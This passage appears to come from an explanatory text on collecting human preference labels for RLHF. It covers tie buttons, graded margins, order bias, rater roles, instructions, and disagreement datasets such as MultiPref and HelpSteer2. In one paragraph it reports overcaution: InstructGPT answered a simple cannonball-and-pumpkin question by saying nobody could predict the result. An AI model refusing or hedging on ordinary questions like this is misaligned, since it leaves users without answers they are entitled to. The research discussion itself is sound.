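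When people cannot declare a tie, some answer "I don't know" instead. All the interfaces that Ou and colleagues tested had this option. In the summary task, people who had to rank without ties used it about six times as often as people who could declare ties, according to the fitted statistical model. In the photograph task, the difference was smaller and could have been due to chance. Many of those who answered "I don't know" presumably thought the summaries were equally good but had no way to say so. The experiment did not include a forced choice between two results with neither a tie nor an "I don't know" option, which is the version that reveals the least about indifference.

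An "equal" vote can mean that both responses are good or that both are useless. Chatbot Arena gave visitors a separate "both are bad" button, the only option in the table of designs that records anything about absolute quality. But the code that the arena's makers published in 2023 counted either kind of tie as half a win for each model, so two excellent answers and two terrible ones had the same effect on the leaderboard scores. Developers can still use the "both are bad" votes to find prompts on which every candidate fails.

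A "can't tell" button lets raters skip clips or texts they don't understand, which keeps guesses out of the data. Christiano and colleagues left the skipped pairs out of their database. But with text, raters are likely to skip the technical questions first, so the remaining labels will come mostly from prompts that were easy to judge.

### Whether to record how strong the preference is

Choosing A over B doesn't show whether the rater found A far better or could barely tell the two apart. Stiennon's team used a nine-point scale that ran from certainty that one summary was better to certainty that the other was. Llama 2's raters marked their choice as significantly better, better, slightly better, or negligibly better or unsure. The first scale measures confidence, while the second mainly measures the size of the difference. A rater can be certain that correcting a comma improves a text but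 think the improvement trivial, or believe that one of two conflicting medical answers must be much better without being sure which.

Stiennon's team used only the winner in training. Meta's team put the degree into the loss, as a margin m:

loss = -ln σ(r(x, y_w) - r(x, y_l) - m)

In one version, the margin m was 1 for "significantly better", 2/3 for "better", 1/3 for "slightly better" and 0 for the weakest degree. If the winner scores 1.10 higher than the loser, the loss is 0.29 without a margin and 0.64 with a margin of 1. The larger loss makes training push the two scores further apart.

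The margin raised the reward model's accuracy in predicting raters' choices by only about half a percentage point. The degrees of preference were more useful for judging which labels to trust. Meta's reward model predicted about 80% of the choices that raters had called significantly better, but about 55% of those they had called negligibly better or unsure, which is little better than chance.

Asking for degrees of preference also brings back the problem of strict and lenient examiners, because one rater's "significantly" may be another's "slightly". Ou and colleagues recommend the graded ranking and report that it guided the optimiser better than every other interface. Their figures support this for photographs but not for summaries, where the graded ranking had no reliable advantage over the two plain rankings and the estimate favoured the two-way choice.

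The comparison also mixes interfaces with software, because the sliders, the two-way choice and the rankings each needed a different optimiser. In the summary task, people using the graded ranking declared about twice as many ties as people using the plain ranking with ties, and in the photograph task about four times as many, according to the fitted models. But the optimiser discarded ties, so the experiment shows that people will give this extra information when the interface allows it, but not how much a model could gain from it.

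### Which response goes on the left

If raters read the response on the left first and favour it for that reason, its measured lead grows by a constant. If that constant is 0.4, the left-hand response would win 60% of the time when the two are equally good. Response A, with its true lead of 1.10, would win 82% of the time on the left and 67% on the right. Putting A on a random side gives an average of 74%, very close to the 75% it would win without the bias. But if A came from a new model that the developer always put on the left, the developer would measure a lead of 1.50 instead of 1.10.

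Ohio elections provide a clean measure of how order affects people's choices, because the state rotates the order of candidates' names from one precinct to the next. In 1998, the psychologists Joanne Miller and Jon Krosnick compared votes for the same candidates in different positions. Candidates did about 2.5 percentage points better on average when listed first than when listed last, and the effect was stronger where the ballot did not show their parties. Order seems to matter most to people who have little else to go on, and a rater comparing two similar responses is in the same situation.

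Randomizing the side on which each option appears is easy and protects the pooled share from side bias, but it does not correct any single label. The preference label does not record the side, so the side becomes hidden context that affected the choice but that the reward model cannot take into account.

Developers can test whether order affects an AI judge's verdict by showing it the same pair both ways, because the judge doesn't remember the first showing. Bansal and colleagues did this with GPT-3.5-Turbo for every pair and recorded a tie whenever the verdict flipped. This rule helps explain why the model tied more often than the human raters, who had an "equal" button and tied in 31% of comparisons. The researchers describe the model as hedging, but their count combines real indifference with verdicts that depended on the order. A person would remember the pair, so the nearest equivalent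 is to use at least two raters per pair and vary the order between them.

### How to display long responses

Longer samples give raters more to judge, but also more to forget. Christiano and colleagues had to balance information against rater time when they chose the length of their video clips. With very short clips, raters spent most of their effort working out what was happening. Beyond a certain length, the time they needed grew in proportion to the length of the clip. Longer clips gave the reward model more information per clip but less per frame, so the team looked for the shortest length at which this proportional growth had begun. Even so, short clips of the Atari game Qbert may have been too confusing to judge, and an agent trained on human choices never got past the game's first level.

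Shortening a written response changes what raters judge, but a developer can rearrange it instead. In *DxHF*, Shi, Cheng and colleagues (2025) built a screen that breaks both responses into short claims. GPT-4 splits a sentence such as "he has written and directed two short films" into two statements, one about writing and one about directing. Another model estimates how relevant each claim is to the question, and the screen shows less relevant claims in lighter grey. It also draws lines between similar claims in the two responses. Raters can still read the full texts.

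In their main experiment, 160 people made five comparisons with this screen and five with an ordinary one. Their choices matched the existing labels in a public dataset 66.3% of the time with the new screen and 61.6% with the ordinary one. They also took 18 seconds longer on average with the new screen. The improvement rose from 4.7 to 6.4 percentage points when the researchers excluded participants who had said they were fully certain.

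Shi and colleagues call this an improvement in accuracy, but the existing labels are also human preferences. Greater agreement with them could mean that people missed fewer facts, or that the shading directed everyone's attention to the same claims. One participant described the ordinary screen as "all my own personal interpretation" and the new one as highlighting what to take into account. Raters are less likely to act on something they care about if the relevance model shows it in pale grey. The researchers also say that the screen does not suit judgements of coherence, tone or style, which a list of separate claims mostly removes.

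Gooding and colleagues built a new screen that let annotators choose which words to emphasize. Clicking a word marked it everywhere in the article and the summaries, which made it easier to check whether a summary covered the main points. All six annotators said in written feedback that this was useful, yet one never used it and another accounted for 509 of the 1,836 words marked. The researchers suspect that people may praise a tool because they work for the company that built it, so they trust the record of clicks more. That record also showed how often annotators changed their top choice before submitting, which was related to how well they agreed with one another. Recording these changes can therefore capture some of a rater's doubt without asking about it.

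### When a different format reverses the preference

The design of a task can change which response people prefer, as well as how clearly that preference shows up. In 1971 the psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic asked people to choose between pairs of bets and later to put a price on each bet separately. In one pair, the safe bet offered a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1. The risky bet offered a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2. On average the two bets are worth almost the same, $3.95 and $3.94.

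When people chose between two bets, they often picked the safe one, but when they priced the same two bets, they put a higher price on the risky one. In Lichtenstein and Slovic's first experiment, 127 of 173 participants did this for every pair in which they had chosen the safe bet. Lichtenstein and Slovic explain that people set a price by starting from the amount they could win and then adjusting it too little for the odds. The odds carry more weight when people choose.

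That experiment changed both the question and the number of options people saw, since they chose between two bets but priced them one by one. In 1996 Christopher Hsee changed only the number of options. He asked people to imagine buying a second-hand music dictionary and to say how much they would pay. One dictionary had 10,000 entries and looked like new, and the other had 20,000 entries and a torn cover.

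| Average price offered | 10,000 entries, like new | 20,000 entries, torn cover |
|---|---|---|
| By people who saw both | $19 | $27 |
| By people who saw only one | $24 | $20 |

People who saw only one music dictionary gave little weight to its number of entries, because few people know whether 10,000 is a lot. Anyone can tell that a torn cover is a defect. When people saw both dictionaries, they could compare the number of entries, and it then outweighed the cover. Hsee called this the evaluability hypothesis: a feature that is hard to judge alone gains weight when people can compare it.

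Raters usually see two answers side by side, while chatbot users usually see one. Imagine that one answer to the career prompt gives five well-phrased suggestions, and another gives ten, several of them clumsy. Side by side, the list of ten makes the list of five look thin. Someone who sees only the list of five is unlikely to notice that anything is missing, while someone who sees only the list of ten will notice the clumsy phrasing. If raters behave like Hsee's participants, they will reward length, detail and number of suggestions more than users do.

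Seeing both options can reveal differences that matter, so separate evaluation isn't necessarily the truer measure. The owner of a music dictionary probably does benefit more from 10,000 extra entries than from an intact cover, but only the people who saw both dictionaries could tell. Likewise, when two answers give different dates for the same event, the rater knows that at least one is wrong and can check, whereas a user who sees only one answer may believe it. A developer has to decide whether the score should predict how satisfied people are with a single answer or which answer they would choose if they saw both.

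### How often ratings and choices disagree

Bansal and colleagues ran the closest test for chatbot responses. They had people rate responses one at a time from 1 to 7, and had people compare the same responses in pairs, with "equal" allowed. They then checked, for 500 pairs, whether the higher-rated response also won the comparison.

| Result for the pair | Share of pairs |
|---|---|
| Same result in both formats | 40.6% |
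| A tie in one format and a winner in the other | 45.0% |
| Opposite winners | 14.2% |

The researchers report that the two formats disagree for nearly 60% of pairs. Most of the disagreement comes from ties, which are likely on a seven-point scale when most responses score above the middle. Reversals are much rarer, although they occur in about a third of the pairs where both formats produced a winner.

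Much of this disagreement may have little to do with format, because people who answer the same question also disagree. The researchers compared one person's choice with the majority of three others, giving half credit if only one side said "equal", and found 62.7% agreement. Under the same scoring, the two formats agreed 63.1% of the time. The figures are not strictly comparable, because the first compares a single rater with a group, but switching formats seems to have changed the answers about as much as switching raters did.

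Some reversals look like Hsee's effect. In one case, raters who compared two responses preferred the denser one and found the other dull. Those who rated the responses separately marked the denser one down for being dense and for not following the instructions, and gave the other an average score.

The format also affected which reward model came out ahead. The team trained one reward model on GPT-3.5-Turbo's ratings and another on its comparisons. They used each to select the best of 64 responses from Alpaca-7B, a small chat model, and tested the selected responses against those of an OpenAI model on 553 prompts. When people judged by comparing, Alpaca's win rate rose from 33.9% to 39.2% with the ratings-trained reward model and to 45.1% with the comparison-trained one. When people judged by rating each response, the gains were 5.0 percentage points with the ratings-trained reward model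 and 4.3 with the comparison-trained one, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The gap in the comparison test is barely large enough to be convincing, but a developer who ran only that test would have concluded that training on comparisons was clearly better.

### Comparing answers to different prompts

Ratings are one way to learn what side-by-side choices leave out. Another is to compare answers to two different prompts, as Bansal, Suvarna and colleagues (2025) did in *Comparing Bad Apples to Good Oranges*. The rater decides which answer serves its own prompt better. In one example, a person asks why a dog without fleas keeps scratching, and the answer suggests dry skin as the cause and recommends a bath. Another person asks for chili recipes, and the answer says that it can't help and then contradicts itself. Both answers had lost in ordinary comparisons, but the advice about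 the dog won this one because it at least answered the question.

Comparing answers to different prompts puts their scores on a common scale, which ordinary comparisons cannot do. When both answers had won their earlier comparisons, or both had lost, the judges still preferred one of them 71% of the time. When one had won and the other had lost, the judges did not prefer the earlier winner in 48% of cases, mostly because they called it a tie. Both figures average the judgements of human raters and ChatGPT.

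The team takes the 48% as a sign that preferences depend on context, but at least part of it has a simpler explanation. An answer that beat a terrible alternative may be worse than one that lost to an excellent one, and a rater who says so is being consistent.

The new comparisons also helped in training. The team adapted direct preference optimization to use them alongside ordinary comparisons. The resulting model's win rate against reference answers was higher than that of a model trained in the usual way, by 5.2 percentage points on summaries and 3.3 on dialogues. It had trained on twice as many comparisons, but it still led by 4.2 points on summaries when the totals were equal and half of its comparisons were the new kind. ChatGPT both supplied the training labels and judged the results, so the gain is direct evidence that the new comparisons carry extra information about ChatGPT's preferences,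 but only indirect evidence about people's.

Human raters find it somewhat harder to compare responses to different prompts. Two people agreed on 62% of summary comparisons across prompts and 69% of those within the same prompt, though for dialogues the difference was only about one percentage point. Some pairings make little sense. The researchers give the example of comparing an answer about cooking fried rice, which should be helpful, with an answer about stealing a neighbour's wifi, which should avoid harm. They suggest pairing only prompts that are reasonably similar.

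## What question does the rater take the task to be asking?

A rater who compares an answer about fried rice with one about stealing wifi has to decide what "better" means before choosing. The same problem arises with two answers to the same prompt, though it is easier to overlook. In the career example, answer A is a short list and answer B is longer and more sympathetic. One rater picks B because she likes it more. Another also likes B more, but picks A because he thinks its advice is more likely to work, which is a judgement of fact. A third picks A because she guesses that most people who ask for five ideas want only the list. A fourth picks B because he remembers that the company asks for warmth in its guidelines.

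The database now holds two wins for each response. A developer might read this as an even split in taste, but only two of the raters chose by their own taste, and both preferred B.

### Three jobs a rater can do

Developers rarely say which of these questions they want answered. Coyne (2026) argues in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* that they should, because raters can do three different jobs.

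He calls the rater's simplest job "extension." A system's designers can't judge every response themselves, so raters try to answer as the designers would. Designers who disagree with a rater's choice have no reason to defer to it.

A rater can also supply evidence by telling the designers something they don't know. This may be a fact, such as whether a drug dose is safe, or a community's opinion, such as whether people find a word offensive. Designers who ignored such a choice would lose information.

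The last job is to exercise authority, where a choice counts because of who made it. Coyne compares the raters to a "mini-legislature". He doesn't think a lone contractor has this authority, but a random or representative group might if the developer has agreed to be bound by the group's decisions.

| Role | Who should rate | Wording that suits it | How to check the labels | What disagreement means |
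|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extension | People who judge as the designers would | "Which best fits company policy?" | Against the designers' own labels, or raters against one another | Noise |
| Evidence about facts | People who know the subject | "Given what you know, do you think that this model output is true?" | Raters against one another | Error, which a majority vote can reduce |
| Evidence about a community | A representative sample, or people who know the community well | "Do you think that most people would find this offensive?" | Neither check fits | The spread of opinion that the designers wanted to measure |
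| Authority | A random, representative sample | "Do you think the system should not be able to produce this output?" | Neither check fits | A dispute that needs a fair procedure |

The last column has consequences for majority voting. A majority of five raters who err independently is usually right about a fact more often than one rater is. But if a fluent mistake fools them, so that each is right only 40% of the time, the majority is right only 32% of the time, which is why raters' knowledge of the subject is important. When 30% of a community finds a joke offensive, a majority vote records the joke as inoffensive and leaves out the 30%'s view. Where raters have authority, arithmetic alone can't settle whether a majority should prevail or a minority deserves extra weight.

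Some combinations of roles are incoherent. A developer who dismisses raters for disagreeing with the designers can't also claim that those raters decided independently. Raters can serve as both evidence and authority, as a jury does. People respect a jury's verdict partly because it tends to be right and partly because the jurors were picked at random. Treating raters as an extension of the designers usually conflicts with treating them as evidence, but Coyne allows an exception when the designers' own preference is simply that the system should get the facts right.

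### Which job the landmark projects gave their raters

Coyne finds extension in the early OpenAI papers, where raters apply the researchers' own judgments. Ouyang and colleagues write that they are aligning InstructGPT to "our preferences, as the researchers designing this study". Stiennon's team wanted summaries that were as good as possible "according to our judgments", and Ziegler's team gave raters about 100 comparisons it had labeled itself to learn from.

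Coyne reads *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* as a case of evidence. The Anthropic team mostly let crowdworkers decide for themselves what "helpful" and "harmless" meant. The team chose workers for the sophistication and variety of their conversations with the model, did not filter them by agreement, and hoped to benefit from the "wisdom of the crowd". Coyne also counts a 2022 DeepMind project led by Amelia Glaese as a case of evidence. Its raters looked for violations of rules such as "Do not offer financial advice".

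He gives two examples of authority. Jury learning, which Mitchell Gordon and colleagues introduced in 2022, lets whoever builds a classifier decide which groups' labels count and in what proportion. A 2024 method by Shyam Sundhar Ramesh and colleagues prioritizes the groups that a model serves worst.

Some of these classifications are uncertain. A rule against financial advice is also a company policy, so raters who apply it may be extending the designers' judgement as much as reporting a fact. In jury learning, the builder picks the jury and so keeps much of the authority. The clearest cases are all ones in which raters extend the designers' judgement, and the papers state that aim outright.

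Coyne also finds projects whose methods conflict with their aims. OpenAI asked candidates which groups' sensitive topics they felt able to judge, which treated them as knowing something the designers did not. Anthropic discussed hard cases with its raters on Slack, which mixed the researchers' opinions into judgements that were supposed to be independent. The criticism of Anthropic seems fair, but Coyne's own exception appears to cover OpenAI, because designers who want to catch offensive speech reliably have good reason to hire people who recognise it.

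Coyne worries more broadly that vague instructions leave each rater to choose a role. OpenAI told raters to check that outputs were "helpful, truthful, and harmless", and he thinks raters could not have known whether to apply company policy, community standards or their own. The guidelines do define these terms, but "helpful" means following the user's intention, including answering the question the user meant to ask, so raters also have to guess what a stranger wanted. Coyne suggests that such confusion partly explains why raters often disagree, but he has not tested this on raters and calls for studies that would.

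There is also a moral risk that a company could present its model as the work of independent or representative raters while steering those raters through hiring and instructions. The company would then seem to share responsibility for the model's behaviour with people who had little control over it.

### How hiring and instructions narrow the question

OpenAI screened its raters for agreement with its researchers before hiring them. Ouyang and colleagues compared each candidate's sensitive-content flags and response rankings with their own, and graded the replies candidates wrote to sensitive prompts. The rough cutoffs were 75% agreement with the researchers and 6 out of 7 for the writing. The test doesn't distinguish candidates who share the researchers' standards from those who are good at predicting them.

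Once the work began, the researchers wrote detailed instructions and answered questions about edge cases in a shared chat room. They revised the instructions as they worked out what they wanted to measure, so raters may have answered slightly different questions in different months. Early on, for example, they were asked whether an output was "potentially harmful". The researchers dropped this question because raters had to speculate about how someone would use the text, and replaced it with more specific ones, such as whether the output would be inappropriate from a customer assistant.

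Changing the instructions could change which response wins. Raters put helpfulness to the user first when labeling the training data, but put truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations, which the team says is what it really cared about. If a user asks for a threatening letter, a response that provides one should generally win under the training instructions, while a refusal should win under the evaluation instructions. The preference label would not show which instructions the rater had followed.

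Instructions to raters can also affect the model's behavior. When asked what happens when someone fires a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, InstructGPT's answer was that nobody could accurately predict it. The researchers suspect that this excessive caution arose partly because they had told raters to reward "epistemic humility", but they did not train a second model without that instruction to check.

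Other developers explicitly rule out alternative readings of the task. The guidelines in *Safe RLHF-V* (2025), which covers models that handle images as well as text, ask raters to score helpfulness from 0 to 3 and to ignore safety and moral responsibility. A simple refusal will rarely score even 1. This should make the scores easier to interpret, but a high score no longer means that the rater would want the model to give that answer.

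Pay can lead raters to guess what others think. Suppose a rater prefers B but expects 70% of her colleagues to pick A. If her employer keeps the raters who agree most with the others, A is the safer choice. A time limit can also change the question, because a rater with one minute per pair can tell whether an answer sounds right but may not be able to check whether it is. Ouyang and colleagues list rating being "a paid job" among the influences on their labels, but they did not measure its effect. They say that the effect of different instructions needs more study.

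### What agreement between raters validates

Developers often report agreement as a sign of quality. With two responses, people who guessed at random would agree 50% of the time. The best-known projects did better than that, but they compared different people:

| Project | Whose choices were compared | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Stiennon and colleagues | Researchers with one another | 73% |
| InstructGPT | Screened raters with one another | 73% |
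| InstructGPT | Unscreened raters with one another | 77% |
| Bai and colleagues | Researchers with raters | About 63% |

Agreement among raters measures consistency, and the same figure can have very different causes. Suppose all raters are asking themselves the same question and each gets it wrong 16% of the time. Two of them agree when both are right or both are wrong:

0.84² + 0.16² = 0.73

Now suppose that nobody makes mistakes, but half of a large team judges by factual accuracy and half by company rules, and that these standards favour different responses in 54% of pairs. Two raters drawn at random share a standard half the time and then always agree. Otherwise they agree on the remaining 46% of pairs:

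0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.46 = 0.73

More careful raters would raise the figure in the first example but would make no difference in the second, where the developer would need a clearer question.

In the InstructGPT figures, the unscreened raters also agreed with one another slightly more often than the screened raters did, so there is no sign that screening made raters more consistent. The two groups may have judged different responses, so the gap isn't evidence that screening did harm. Screening was meant to ensure that raters agreed with the researchers, and the 77% measures only how often the unscreened raters agreed with one another.

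The figure for Stiennon's researchers is especially relevant to extension. If researchers on one project disagree about more than a quarter of pairs, "what the designers would choose" has no single answer for those pairs, however well the raters know the designers.

The 63% agreement at Anthropic looks poor by comparison, and it would be poor if the raters' task were extension. But Bai and colleagues let the crowdworkers decide what "helpful" and "harmless" meant, so the low figure may partly reflect different readings of those words. If the raters were there to supply evidence, disagreement with researchers counts against them only if the researchers were right. In a more direct check, reward models trained on the crowdworkers' choices did much better than plain language models on a separate test of helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness written by Anthropic's researchers. This suggests that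 the pooled choices captured much of what the researchers wanted, despite the low agreement on individual pairs.

### Two instructions in one dataset

Anthropic's HH-RLHF data (HH stands for "helpful and harmless") shows how much depends on the instruction. In one task, crowdworkers asked the model for help with ordinary jobs such as writing or planning, and picked the more helpful and honest response at each turn. In the other, they tried to provoke bad behaviour, for example by asking for help with a bank robbery, and picked the more harmful response.

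Suppose a robber asks for help, and one response gives a plan while the other declines. A worker on the helpfulness task would probably pick the plan, and a worker on the harmfulness task, who is asked to pick the more harmful response, would certainly pick it. The same choice marks the plan as behavior to encourage in the first task and to discourage in the second, so developers have to reverse the harmfulness choices before a reward model can learn harmlessness from them.

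Bai and colleagues found that reward models trained mainly on either helpfulness or harmlessness choices did much worse than chance at predicting the other kind. One would expect this of a model that had learned to reward compliance and was then tested on requests for help with crimes. The result doesn't show that helpfulness and harmlessness conflict everywhere, because the workers in the harmfulness task deliberately looked for requests where they do.

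When the researchers combined the two sets, a single reward model learned to favour both help with ordinary requests and polite refusal of harmful ones. Larger models handled different proportions of the two kinds of data better. This probably worked because the content of a conversation usually indicated which instruction the worker had followed. A request for a wedding toast almost certainly came from the helpfulness task, and a request for a robbery plan from the other. A question about drug doses could have come from either, so its wording is a much weaker clue.

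The instruction also affected which conversations the dataset contains. Workers on the helpfulness task steered conversations towards better responses, while those on the harmfulness task steered them towards worse ones. Bai and colleagues chose this design to explore bad behaviour thoroughly, but they say that it is probably not ideal for teaching good behaviour and that it created subtle problems in training.

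### Changing what raters compare

HH-RLHF used different conversations for each of its two instructions. A cleaner test changes the instruction and keeps the options the same. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, 2026) did this with a simple driving game, in which a vehicle on a grid loses 1 point per move, gains 1 per coin and earns 50 for reaching its goal. People learned these rules and then compared pairs of short paths.

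The researchers considered two main theories of what people compare. Under the theory of partial return, which most RLHF methods assume, people add up the points earned on each path. Under the theory of regret, they judge how far the driver's decisions fell short of the best possible ones. In this game, that is

regret = best score possible from the start - (points earned on the path + best score possible from its end)

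If a vehicle is ten moves from the goal, its best possible score is 50 - 10 = 40. One path goes three moves towards the goal and earns -3 points. From there the best possible score is 43, so the regret is 40 - (-3 + 43) = 0. Another path goes three moves the wrong way but picks up two coins, and earns -1. From there the best possible score is 37, so the regret is 40 - (-1 + 37) = 4. Raters will prefer the detour if they compare the points earned, and the direct route if they compare how good the decisions were.

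The team tried three ways of moving people towards either the partial return theory or the regret theory: showing the relevant number beside each path, teaching people to calculate it themselves, and changing only the wording of the question. The neutral wording was "Which path do you prefer?" The alternatives were "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" for partial return and "Which path reflects better decision-making?" for regret.

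| What changed | People per group | Choices moved towards partial return | Choices moved towards regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| The number appeared beside each path | 39 to 43 | Yes | Yes |
| People learned to calculate it | 10 | Yes | Yes |
| People learned it in one game and chose in another | 10 | Yes | No |
| Only the question changed | 9 | Slightly | No clear effect |

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect that calculating regret and then learning a new game tired people out. There was also less room for improvement, because people without special training already chose largely as the regret theory predicts. Many of them evidently took "Which path do you prefer?" as a question about good driving, although the usual RLHF formula treats their answers as a comparison of points.

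Rewording the question takes the least effort of these interventions, but its effect is the hardest to control. In a version of the game with tunnels that sent the vehicle to random places, the team asked "Which path do you prefer to start with?" to get people to consider the points earned together with the prospects at the end of each path. The wording had no clear effect of that kind, but it did shift choices towards regret. With only nine or ten people per group, a few unusual participants could account for a small shift, so these results are better evidence that wording can matter than of how much it matters.

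The distinction between partial return and regret largely disappears when a rater judges a single chatbot response. It would return if raters compared whole conversations, where one assistant might reach a good result by luck and another might make sensible decisions that turned out badly. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues also cite experiments in which people changed their answers because they believed a system would learn from them, sometimes overriding their own judgement to teach it a norm. Raters who do this are judging how the system should behave, even if they were asked a different question.

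### Asking two questions about the same answers

The most direct comparison for written answers comes from *Too Good to Be Real?* (Zhang, Xiang and colleagues, 2026), in which the same people answered two questions about the same pairs. One hundred students who regularly used question-and-answer sites each judged 400 pairs of answers, one from an AI system and the other from a real user of Zhihu, Quora or Reddit. For each pair, they said which answer looked more like the work of a real user and which they would prefer to "like or endorse".

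A model wrote each AI answer in one of three ways: directly, after seeing a real answer as an example, or as a draft from which the researchers' software removed excessive explanation.

| How the AI answer was made | Pairs | AI answer looked more human | AI answer preferred | Majority gave different winners |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written directly | 134 | 6.7% | 60.4% | 56.7% |
| Written after seeing a real answer | 134 | 25.4% | 63.4% | 45.5% |
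| Edited to explain less | 132 | 31.1% | 67.4% | 43.9% |

The majority chose different winners for the two questions in 195 of the 400 pairs. Among the directly written answers, judging from the figures, students preferred the AI answer while finding it less human in 74 pairs, and did the opposite in only two. Training a model on the answers to one question would therefore often teach it the reverse of what training on the other would.

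Some of this gap may come from the design. Both questions appeared on the same page, so deciding which answer looked human could have affected which one a student then endorsed. The researchers told students to treat the judgements as separate, but they acknowledge that they can't rule out this effect. The study also asked two distinct questions, whereas most raters get one vague question and interpret it for themselves. No group was asked only "which is better?", so the study can't show which interpretation people would have chosen. Even the preference question is ambiguous, since a person may like an answer for being funny without being willing to endorse what it says.

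## What sways raters, and can their reasons be inferred from their choices?

Even when the question is clear, raters must decide how much accuracy, tone, length and format should count. Their reasons can mix in three ways across a set of choices.

Suppose raters make 100 choices, each between a more accurate response and a friendlier one, and the accurate response wins 60 times. Any of these would explain the count:

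- Every rater weighs both qualities at once. The accurate response wins the 60 pairs in which its lead in accuracy is large enough to outweigh the other's friendliness.
- Every rater uses different criteria for different items, such as accuracy for the 60 factual questions and friendliness for the 40 personal ones.
- Different raters use different criteria. Sixty of the choices come from people who always go by accuracy, and 40 from people who always go by friendliness.

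A reward model could learn to weigh qualities, or to switch criteria with the topic, because the prompt and responses contain the information this requires. But it can't distinguish raters who favor accuracy from those who favor friendliness, because the rater's identity is hidden context, missing from the model's input. The best the model can do is predict a 60-40 split for every such pair of responses.

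Real datasets probably contain all three mixtures, plus mistakes. *Beyond Consensus* (Xu and Jurgens, 2026), a survey of more than 110 works on disagreement between annotators, traces it to the data (an ambiguous text), the task (unclear guidelines) and the annotators themselves. It also separates systematic variation, which a model could learn, from random variation, which it could not. The random part is not small, since Abercrombie and colleagues (2025), cited in the survey, found that people gave inconsistent answers about 25% of the time across four language-labelling tasks.

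### What divides raters

Most public datasets keep one label per pair, which hides any disagreement between raters. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) published the individual judgements behind two datasets previously released only in pooled form.

For MultiPref, four raters judged each of about 10,000 pairs. They picked a winner or declared a tie, and said whether the winner was significantly or slightly better. For HelpSteer2, three to five raters judged each of about 12,000 pairs, scoring each response separately from 1 to 5. The researchers inferred preferences from these scores, treating a one-point difference as slight and anything larger as significant. They counted a pair as divided if raters disagreed about which response was better and at least one of them had a significant preference. By this definition, 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs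 were divided.

As with agreement rates, careless errors could produce such figures as easily as different tastes could. If each rater erred 12% of the time, four raters would split on about 40% of pairs. To explain the disagreements, the researchers read 100 disputed pairs from each dataset and listed ten causes.

| Cause | Example | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous prompt | Two readings of "Pretend you are a postgresql server" | 20% | 22% |
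| Length and detail | 356 words or 53 on whether a gold or silver necklace is the better gift | 38% | 44% |
| Format | A numbered list or headings to compare two styles of hot pot | 20% | 32% |
| Aesthetic taste | Two bean recipes in the style of "Jabberwocky" | 14% | 22% |
| Complexity | A more or less technical account of Schrödinger's cat | 10% | 10% |
| Safety | Objecting to physical discipline for pets, or describing it | 16% | 0% |
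| Capabilities | Giving up on a garbled sum, or trying to read it | 4% | 4% |
| Complying or refusing | Helping with a game about overthrowing the US government, or declining | 5% | 4% |
| Two kinds of refusal | Different objections to a loaded question about Latinos | 20% | 0% |
| Errors | Two dubious algorithms for a problem in number theory | 14% | 24% |

Each column adds up to about 160% because disagreement over one pair could have several causes. Even people trying to explain a disagreement often could not settle on a single reason for it.

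To check the coding, three of the researchers labelled the causes of disagreement in 50 new pairs from each dataset. Their agreement, measured by kappa, was 0.59 for MultiPref and 0.58 for HelpSteer2 when only identical sets of causes counted as a match. With credit for partly matching sets, agreement was 0.68 and 0.62. The categories are therefore usable, but two careful readers will fairly often explain the same disagreement differently.

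Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreements come from individual taste rather than error. They estimate that factors such as length, complexity and ambiguous prompts influence more than 75% of disagreements. That share may be too high, because the coders couldn't see the raters' thinking and coded only pairs on which raters disagreed. Responses often differ in length even when raters agree, so a coder may notice a difference in length that didn't cause the disagreement. Errors may be undercounted, because a coder can miss them as easily as a rater can. The causes of disagreement also depend on the prompts. MultiPref includes prompts from Anthropic's harmlessness data, which probably explains why disputes over refusals are so much more common there.

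### How reward models score divided pairs

A reward model trained with the Bradley-Terry loss can give two responses suitably close scores when raters disagree about them only if it can predict that disagreement from the texts. Zhang and colleagues tested this by training reward models on each dataset, once with the majority's label for each pair and once with every rater's label. The table shows the average probability that the models assigned to the response they scored higher.

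| Held-out pairs | MultiPref, majority labels | MultiPref, all labels | HelpSteer2, majority labels | HelpSteer2, all labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raters agreed on a winner | 79% | 67% | 75% | 72% |
| Most raters saw a tie | 66% | 58% | 67% | 63% |
| Raters were divided | 80% | 66% | 72% | 68% |
| Divided, with significant preferences on both sides | 82% | 69% | 73% | 69% |

The models gave two responses closer scores when raters called them a tie, so they had learned something about when responses are equally good. But the gap between scores was almost as large when raters disagreed about which response was better as when they agreed, and in MultiPref it was largest where they disagreed most strongly. Training on every rater's label narrowed the gap for all pairs without helping the models distinguish disagreement from agreement. When the researchers used the gap to identify strongly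 divided pairs, single-score models did slightly worse than guessing, though models that predict a spread of scores did better.

A language model acting as judge behaved similarly, naming a winner for 73% of the MultiPref pairs on which raters agreed and 74% of those on which they were divided. A large gap in scores is therefore poor evidence that raters agreed.

### Finding the features that predict choices

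Reading pairs by hand works for a few hundred disagreements. The method that Movva and colleagues developed searches a whole dataset for differences that go with winning, without a list of suspects drawn up in advance. It has five steps:

1. A model turns each response into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning.
2. The researchers subtract response B's embedding from response A's, so that whatever the two have in common largely cancels out.
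3. A small neural network called a sparse autoencoder learns to rebuild these differences from 32 features, using only about four for any one pair. A positive value means that A has more of the feature, and a negative value means that B does.
4. GPT-5 reads five pairs with large values of a feature and describes what separates the responses, for example "uses emojis". A smaller model applies the description to 300 other pairs, and the researchers drop descriptions that don't match the feature's values better than chance.
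5. A regression estimates how each remaining feature relates to the choice.

The regression has the form

P(A chosen) = σ(a + b × feature + c × difference in length)

where σ is the same function as in the Bradley-Terry formula. The coefficient b shows how strongly the feature goes with winning among pairs that have the same difference in length. The researchers then convert it into a change in win rate, which is easier to read.

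On average, about 20 of the 32 features passed the check in step 4. The descriptions summarize the features only loosely, with an average correlation of 0.33. Still, the features predicted choices fairly well, scoring 0.67 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A reward model that could use the full texts scored 0.77.

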